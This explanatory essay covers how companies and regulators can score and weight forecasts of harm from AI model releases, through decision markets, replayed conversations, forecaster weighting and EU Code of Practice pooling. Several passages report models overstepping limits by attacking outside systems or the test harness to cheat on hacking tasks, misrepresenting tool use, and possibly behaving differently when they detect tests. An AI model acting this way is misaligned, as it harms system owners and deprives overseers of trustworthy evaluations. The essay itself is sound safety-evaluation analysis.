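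OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That release doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the earlier version, because the company scrapped that version to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A question about "the next Astra model" would have resolved on GPT-6.2, and the forecaster who said 40% might have got a bad score because OpenAI had fixed the problem. A question should name the version and the safeguards, and should become void if the company releases something else.

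### A forecast for each option

The usual remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts of harm, one for each action the company might take. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the options might have been to release it in October as it was, release it with extra monitoring, or hold it back. Holding a model back also carries risk, because models can cause harm during testing. OpenAI's agents once broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test.

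Conditional forecasts let the company score each forecaster on the release option it chose, including the safeguards that came with that option. They also show whether two forecasters disagree about the model or about the safeguards. But the company can't score forecasts for the options it didn't choose, so a forecaster could say anything about them without penalty.

Wording matters here too, because a release is itself evidence about the model. Suppose a company has yet to run its final tests, which are equally likely to go well or badly. The chance of harm is 2% if they go well and 20% if they go badly. The company will certainly release the model after good results, but only one time in ten after bad ones. The probability of harm *given that the company releases the model* is then

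$$\frac{0.5\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.20}{0.55}\approx 3.6\%.$$

If the company released the model whatever the tests showed, the risk would be 11%. A manager who read the 3.6% as the risk of releasing without waiting for the tests would underestimate it by a factor of three. The company can mostly avoid this mistake by running the tests first and giving forecasters everything the managers will see.

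### Decision markets and their lotteries

A *decision market* uses conditional forecasts to choose an action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes it as a prediction market for each option plus a rule that turns the markets' forecasts into a decision. The obvious rule, taking the option with the best forecast, can reward forecasters for lying.

Suppose a company must choose between two safeguards for a release, an automatic filter and identity checks on users. The markets put the chance of harm at 5% with the filter and 8% with identity checks, and the company will pick whichever is lower when trading ends. One trader has discovered that the filter is easy to get around and that the real risk with it is 20%. The market pays her for improving its Brier score. If she says 20%, the company switches to identity checks, the market cancels all bets on the filter, and she earns nothing.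 If she says 7%, the company keeps the filter and she can expect to earn

$$(0.05-0.20)^2-(0.07-0.20)^2=0.0056.$$

So she says 7%, and the company chooses the option with a 20% risk, believing it is safer. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) traces the problem to the fact that only one option produces an outcome, so ordinary proper scoring rules no longer make honesty the best strategy.

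A lottery fixes the incentive. Suppose the company takes the favoured option with 99% probability and the other with 1%, and divides each payment by the probability of the option it took. If the trader says 20%, the company uses the filter only one time in a hundred, but it then pays her a hundred times as much. Her expected payment is $(0.05-0.20)^2=0.0225$, four times what she can expect from saying 7%. A theorem from 2011, restated in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), shows that such markets need a lottery, because honesty is strictly the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being taken.

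Suppose one option is an unrestricted release with a 10% chance of killing a thousand people. A lottery with a 1% chance of selecting that option would create a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster, purely to keep forecasters honest. The company could reduce the lottery's chance to one in a million, but it would then have to multiply some payments by a million. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, point out that small probabilities make the rewards highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses. Forecasters must also believe that the company would carry out the release if the lottery selected it, but they would know that no responsible company would do so.

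Choosing by lottery is acceptable when the company would be content with any of the options, such as two safeguards of similar strength or two release dates a week apart. This would encourage honest forecasts about those options, but not about the release people are worried about.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a way to do without the lottery. If forecasters all report at the same time, without seeing the other reports, none of them can be sure which option will win, and that uncertainty can replace the lottery. This doesn't work when the choice is already settled, as when everybody knows that a company won't release a Critical model without safeguards.

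### Forecasting a signal instead

Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the lottery by having forecasters predict a private signal that the decision-maker holds about an option, instead of the option's outcome. For example, an AI company could commission a test from an outside laboratory, keep the result sealed until all the forecasts are in, and score the forecasts against it. The scores then don't depend on what the company decides, so it can always choose the option that looks best.

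In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal is right two-thirds of the time. If a release would cause harm with probability $\theta$, the chance of a bad signal is

$$\tfrac23\theta+\tfrac13(1-\theta)=\tfrac13+\tfrac13\theta.$$

A forecaster who puts the risk at 30% should therefore give a bad signal a 43.3% chance, and one who puts it at 3% should give it 34.3%. Those two forecasts are easy to tell apart. But the specialist who gave a biological attack a 3% chance and the tournament winner who gave it 0.1% would give the signal 34.3% and 33.4%, so it would barely distinguish them. For rare harms, the method needs a signal with almost no false alarms.

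The method also requires knowing how reliable the signal is, which a company can learn only from outcomes. Like proxy scores, it favours forecasters who share the stand-in's errors.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that organisers without a private signal get one from an adviser, who receives a share of the organiser's reward as an incentive to report honestly. An AI company would have to subtract the cost of any harm from that reward, because an adviser with a share of the revenue alone would want the model released. Another version takes the signal from two people who can't confer, and pays them for agreeing in a way that penalises blind agreement. Wang and Pfeiffer tested only the version in which the organiser already has a private signal, and they tested it in a simulation. The simulated forecasters learned to perform about as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information, which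 is encouraging but is limited evidence of how people would behave.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, forecasters can estimate the chance of a serious incident during a two-week trial with 50 vetted organisations, and then the chance during the first month of general access if the trial goes well. The first forecast resolves early enough to help the company decide how much to trust the second. GPT-6 Astra's stages were only days apart, which is long enough to find glaring faults but little else.

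A company can also randomise access during a staged release. If it has approved 200 organisations but can start with only 100, it can choose them at random and compare security incidents in the two groups. This would measure the effect of access to the model without exposing anyone to a release the company considers unsafe, but only among approved customers. If the trial goes badly, the company will stop, so forecasts about general access will be scored only for models that passed the trial.

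### Questions that the decision leaves alone

It is safest to score forecasters on the steps between benchmark and harm that a company can observe whatever it decides about release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method that can supply such questions. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. They then measure how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour and use that rate as a forecast for the released model.

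The method was tested on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from deliberately difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model.

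The final step, comparing predictions with real use, happens only if the company releases the model. But a company can also replay old conversations with a model that it later withholds, so it could score outside forecasters on the replayed rates of a withheld GPT-6.1 Astra as easily as on those of a released GPT-6 Astra. A milder form of the selective labels problem remains, because the method's errors are known only for released models. If companies release the models with low replayed rates, those will include the models whose real rates the replay underestimated.

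Purpose-built tests don't depend on release either, but small differences between them can change the results a lot. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A forecaster who expected Astra to stay within bounds would look excellent on OpenAI's test but poor on the version of the institute's test that didn't mention internet access.

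Astra also often considered that the institute's challenges might be simulated, so it may behave differently with customers. This is less of a problem with replayed conversations. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of replayed ones. Replays are therefore probably the better source of questions for judging forecasters on common misbehaviour. They help little with rare disasters, because a replay, like any small test, will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

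## Choosing and weighting forecasters before their scores are in

Tests and replayed conversations let a company score some forecasts before it decides whether to release a model, but most forecasts of harm will still be unresolved by then. Managers therefore have to make one decision based on conflicting forecasts. They also need to know whether better evidence about the forecasters could change that decision, because if it couldn't, there is no point in waiting for it.

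### The break-even probability

Suppose a three-month delay would cost $30 million and prevent a harm that would cost $1 billion. If $p$ is the probability of the harm, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost of delay, delaying is cheaper on average when

$$pL>C.$$

The break-even probability is $C/L$, here 3%. Forecaster A puts the chance of harm at 1%, so by A's forecast the expected loss from a release is $10 million and the company should go ahead. By Forecaster B's forecast of 10%, the expected loss is $100 million and the company should delay.

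If the managers trust the two equally, the average forecast is 5.5% and they should delay. To reverse that, they need to put enough weight $w$ on A that

$$0.01w+0.10(1-w)<0.03,$$

which requires $w$ to exceed 7/9, or about 78%. Those are odds of 3.5 to 1, so managers who start from equal trust need evidence that favours A by a Bayes factor of 3.5.

A track record could supply that evidence. Suppose A and B are the forecasters who said 70% and 60% on independent events that each had a 70% chance. A's log score is better on average by

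$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx 0.0216$$

per question. Since $\ln 3.5\approx 1.25$, the evidence reaches 3.5 to 1 after 58 resolved questions on average. That is far fewer than the 520 needed to tell the two apart reliably, because here the company can act on 78% confidence. Luck still matters, though. After 58 questions there is only about an even chance that the evidence has reached 3.5 to 1, and an 80% chance takes about 160.

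The decision can depend as much on the other numbers as on the forecasters. If the delay would only halve the risk, the break-even probability doubles from 3% to 6%, and release becomes the better choice at the same average forecast of 5.5%. The company also has to count other people's losses. A company that would bear only a tenth of the billion dollars, and ignored the rest, would calculate a break-even of 30% and release the model even if it believed B.

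### When a better record would change nothing

If B had said 2% instead of 10%, both forecasts would be below the break-even probability of 3%, and every weighting would favour release. Scores can change the decision only when the forecasts fall on different sides of that probability. Even then, they may change it in only one direction. The managers in the example are already delaying, so evidence in favour of B would not change their decision.

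A record also loses force if skill at answering ordinary questions may not carry over to forecasting the harm. Suppose that if skill doesn't carry over, A and B are equally likely to be right about the harm. The trust the company should place in A is then

$$ct+\frac{1-c}{2},$$

where $c$ is the chance that skill carries over and $t$ is the company's confidence that A is better at ordinary questions. That total still has to reach 78%.

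| Chance that skill carries over | Confidence needed that A is better at ordinary questions | Resolved questions needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 58 |
| 80% | 85% | 79 |
| 60% | 96% | 151 |
| 51% | More than 100% | No number is enough |

The last row is plausible. A company would put the chance of carry-over at 51% if it were 80% sure of each premise behind it: that skill is stable, that both kinds of question require the same skill, and that conditions have not changed. Even if A's record proved beyond doubt that A was better at ordinary questions, the weighted forecast would be about 3.2%, and the company should still delay.

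Sometimes a record could change the decision but would cost too much to wait for. Suppose B had said 4%, so that the average was 2.5% and the company was about to release at an expected loss of $25 million. Suppose also that waiting a month, at a cost of $10 million, would show for certain which forecaster was right. If A was right, the company would then release, at an expected total cost of $20 million. If B was right, it would finish the three-month delay, at a total cost of $30 million. The average is $25 million, the same as the expected loss from releasing at once. The company should therefore wait no more than a month even to learn for certain who is right, and a few dozen resolved questions would give it much less information than that.

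If B says 10% and the company is delaying anyway, waiting for scores during the delay costs nothing extra. But the later the scores arrive, the more strongly they must favour A to justify an early release. If the new safeguards only work once they are finished, releasing after one month would save the remaining $20 million in delay costs. The break-even probability is then 2%, and the evidence must favour A by 8 to 1. After two months the break-even probability is 1%, which is A's own forecast, so no record could justify an early release.

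### Equal weights, performance weights and medians

With a longer list of forecasters, the company must choose how to combine their forecasts. Equal weights require no track record. Performance weights give more influence to people with better scores, but some weighting rules hardly respond to the record. One rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's average Brier score. On the events with a 70% chance, A's expected score is 0.21 and B's is 0.22, so A gets 51% of the weight, however many questions resolve. The combined forecast of harm stays at about 5.4%. If the company instead multiplies its odds by the Bayes factor after each question, A's weight eventually approaches 100%.

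That second rule also responds to luck. After ten questions, there is about a 15% chance that nine or more of the events have happened, which favours A by at least 3 to 1, and about a 15% chance that five or fewer have, which favours B by about 2 to 1 or more.

Economists have often found that simple averages of forecasts beat carefully weighted ones. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute this to errors in estimating the weights, which can reduce accuracy by more than good weights would improve it. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) propose ranking people by a cue such as their accuracy on several recent judgements, then taking a simple average of the top five or so. This worked well across a wide range of conditions in simulations and 90 existing data sets, while averaging everybody and following one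 person each did badly under some of those conditions.

There is also evidence for weighting experts by performance. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which engineers and risk analysts use, scores experts on questions from their own field, often only about ten, to which the analyst knows the answers. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the resulting weights on questions left out of the scoring. Performance weights did better than equal weights in most of 33 studies. Cooke has a stake in the method, but the result is plausible because some experts are so overconfident that ten questions are enough to reveal it, and the method can give them almost no weight.

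These findings are consistent if short records can identify bad forecasters but not rank good ones. A company with a few dozen resolved questions should therefore use them to drop its weakest panelists and weight the rest equally. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts. They also describe a "contribution score", which measures how much including a given person changes the group's accuracy. This is useful because a forecaster with a good record adds little if they make the same mistakes as everyone else.

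Weights should also be based on accuracy on questions about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A company that had set its weights by accuracy on elections and wars would have given the most influence to superforecasters, one of the least accurate groups on AI. But Todd's grades cover a single period of fast progress, so they don't justify giving company leaders the most influence from now on.

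Medians protect against a single careless or dishonest answer. Suppose five forecasters say 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 25%. The median is 1% and the average is 5.9%, so with a break-even of 3% the median favours release and the average favours delay. If the 25% is a typing error, the median is the better guide. But if each forecaster has an equal chance of being right, the correct probability for the decision is the average, because the one-in-five chance that the risk is 25% accounts for most of the expected loss. The company should ask the outlier for reasons before it picks a formula. (Some forecasting researchers average the logarithms of the odds, which reduces the influence of high forecasts when the rest are low. Applied to A's 1% and B's 10%, this gives 3.2%, barely above the break-even.)

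### What delayed feedback costs

A company that releases model after model can adjust the weight it gives each forecaster as outcomes arrive. Online learning, a branch of computer science, studies how well this can work. Regret, the usual measure, is how much worse the company's total score is than that of the forecaster who turns out to be best.

Suppose first that every outcome arrives before the next forecast. The company starts with equal weights and multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. With $N$ forecasters, its combined forecast gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least $1/N$ of the probability that the best forecaster gave it. Its regret in log score over any number of releases is therefore at most $\ln N$, which is 0.69 for two forecasters.

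Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show how late outcomes weaken such guarantees. Suppose the outcome of each release becomes known only in time for the twelfth release after it. The company can keep twelve separate sets of weights and use them in rotation, so that one set handles releases 1, 13, 25 and so on. Each set then always has the outcomes of its own earlier releases. But each can cost up to 0.69, so the limit on total regret rises to about 8.3. In general, if a method's regret over $n$ releases is at most $R(n)$ with prompt outcomes, rotating $d$ copies of it gives a limit of

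$$d\,R(n/d).$$

This limit holds even if the outcomes arrive in the most misleading order possible. Delay does less harm if conditions are stable and the outcomes are independent draws from the same process. Joulani and colleagues show that, in that case, the total error added by delay depends on how many outcomes are outstanding at once and doesn't keep growing with the number of releases.

A company that releases six models a year and asks forecasters about harm within five years of each release will release 30 models before the first question closes without a harm. Until then, the weights it gives its forecasters will not change unless a harm occurs or it counts open questions as partial evidence. Its choice of starting weights will therefore largely determine how much each forecaster counts in those release decisions.

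The theory also makes assumptions that are hard to accept for catastrophes. Regret adds up over many rounds, so later good scores can offset the bad score from a disaster. It is measured only against the company's own forecasters, so it can be zero when all of them say 1% and the true risk is 10%. Researchers usually prove the milder result for delays that don't depend on the outcome. But a question settles early if the harm occurs, so a company that updates only on settled questions will at first favour whoever gave the higher forecasts.

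### Pooled forecasts under the European Code of Practice

The European Union could build a shared record of this kind. AI developers can voluntarily use its Code of Practice to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

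Under Measure 1.1, each signatory sorts the risks from its models into tiers it defines. For each risk, it estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and they may consider aggregate forecasts made with other providers. METR (2025) published a template for these safety frameworks that includes a section on timelines to higher tiers.

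On 27 March 2026, signatories discussed pooling their forecasts anonymously once or twice a year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Code, does not appear to have announced a decision on this by late November. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary from a civil-society project, reports that the signatories' next meeting with the AI Office, on 17 July, instead covered monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a provider accept more risk because a competitor has. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office published its own account of the meeting on 3 August. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) described a stocktaking of AI capabilities, incidents and research automation that the office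 had presented to an advisory forum. Because a stocktaking describes the present, it would complement the forecasts but not replace them.

If signatories go ahead, what anyone can learn will depend on how the forecasts are anonymized. Suppose eight providers forecast whether some signatory's model will cross a given threshold within a year. The AI Office publishes only the median, 40%, and the event happens. The pooled forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. One provider may have said 5% and another 90%, scoring 0.90 and 0.01 respectively, but nobody outside could tell which provider made which forecast or give the better forecaster more weight in the next round.

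A permanent code number for each provider could fix this, since the AI Office could publish a record for "provider 4" without naming it. But with so few participants, readers could easily work out which provider is which, especially if providers forecast their own models. If provider 4 gave a high probability to crossing a tier by June and only one company crossed it, readers would probably guess that provider 4 was that company. Questions that ask all providers about the same event would reveal less. Alternatively, an independent trustee could keep the names and release them after an agreed number of years.

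Companies may forecast more candidly if they are anonymous, because a company's forecast of its own progress reveals its plans to competitors, and a high forecast may attract bad publicity. But anonymous forecasters gain no reputation for accuracy, so they have less reason to put work into their forecasts.

The AI Office may not need the pool to check individual providers. Signatories must notify it of their frameworks, which contain the Measure 1.1 estimates, and must give every update a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. The office can therefore find out which estimate each provider had in place on a given day. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that the Commission can also require providers to produce documents needed to show compliance with certain articles of the Act, and that the AI Office sent its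 first formal requests on 29 August. It is unclear whether that power covers a provider's confidential contribution to a pool, and the power is of little use if the provider has deleted the file.

Vague estimates are a bigger obstacle than anonymity. "Between mid-2027 and early 2028" is an acceptable answer under Measure 1.1, but no proper scoring rule applies unless the range has a probability. There will also be few estimates to score. A provider with tiers for four risks and two updates a year would produce eight forecasts annually. Collecting 58 would take more than seven years, and they would be far from independent because many would be about the same event.

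Pooling the Measure 1.1 estimates as they stand would also combine answers to different questions, because providers define their own tiers and have reached different ones. Suppose two leading providers each forecast a 60% chance of exceeding their highest tier within a year, and six others each forecast 5%. The average is about 19%, but the chance that at least one of the eight exceeds its highest tier is at least 60%, and would be 88% if their progress were independent. A regulator who read the 19% as the chance of a new danger in Europe would badly underestimate that chance. The signatories should first agree on a common threshold, then all forecast when any model will cross it.

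A provider also influences the event it is forecasting. It decides when to train the next model, how much computing power to use, when to run the tests and, within limits, where one tier ends and the next begins. Suppose a provider forecasts a 10% chance of crossing a tier by December, and its new model then looks likely to cross it. If the provider runs the deciding test in December and the model crosses the tier, its Brier score will be 0.81. If it postpones the test until January, its score will be 0.01. A good record on such questions may therefore reflect the provider's control over timing more than its forecasting skill.

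That influence also makes the forecast worth having, because a company knows its own training plans better than any outsider does. The AI Office could use each provider's estimate of its own progress for planning. It could judge the provider's forecasting skill on other companies' models, with an outside laboratory running the tests. The Code's drafters recommended that the office set up a foresight unit because, they said, scanning the frontier was nobody's job. That unit could write the common questions and keep the scores.

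### What to record now

Forecasts can be scored later only if someone records the right information at the time of the decision. The following list would suit a company or a regulator.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The full question, with its deadline, threshold wording, benchmark version and judge | Companies and test-makers change their definitions, and a later reader can't tell which one the forecaster meant. |
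| Each person's probability, or a full curve for a date, before they see anyone else's | Nobody can recover individual forecasts from a median, and people who see the median may copy it. |
| The date of every forecast and revision, and the date of the decision | The score should cover the forecast in place when the company decided, before later news improved it. |
| The test results and other evidence each forecaster saw | Better information can look like better judgement. The same file also lets the company test new forecasters on the old question. |
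| A forecast for each option, with the safeguards it assumes | Only the chosen option will produce an outcome, and safeguards change what that outcome shows. |
| The probability of no serious incident across all the questions | Separate forecasts don't show how strongly the forecaster thinks the risks are connected. |
| A simple trend, a base rate and the forecasts of a comparison group | A grader needs to know how hard the question was, and can't poll people about the past. |
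| Everyone asked, including those who declined or dropped out | If weak forecasters disappear from the record, the rest of the panel looks better than it was. |
| Each forecaster's financial interest and power over the outcome | A forecaster who can bring the event about may score well without foresight. |
| The decision, the break-even probability and the weights used | These show whose warnings the managers acted on, and so which outcomes the decision prevented or altered. |
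| Incidents, near misses and attempts that safeguards blocked | These are the outcomes that arrive soonest, and they may show that a warning was right even if no harm followed. |

Some of these records are easy to lose. The European Commission's chapter warns that information about serious incidents may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of them, and says providers should start keeping track beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says providers should store their model documentation for at least ten years. Keeping forecasts for ten years would be long enough for a question about harm within five years, but a forecast for 2050 would have to be kept longer, by an organization that expects to still exist then.

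The company should also be able to prove that nobody has edited the file. It can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. It should add a long random password to each forecast before computing the hash. Otherwise, an outsider could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until one matched. When the question resolves, the company publishes the forecast and the password so that anyone can check them against the hash. It should also give an outsider copies of all the forecasts at the start, so that it can't withhold its worst ones unnoticed.
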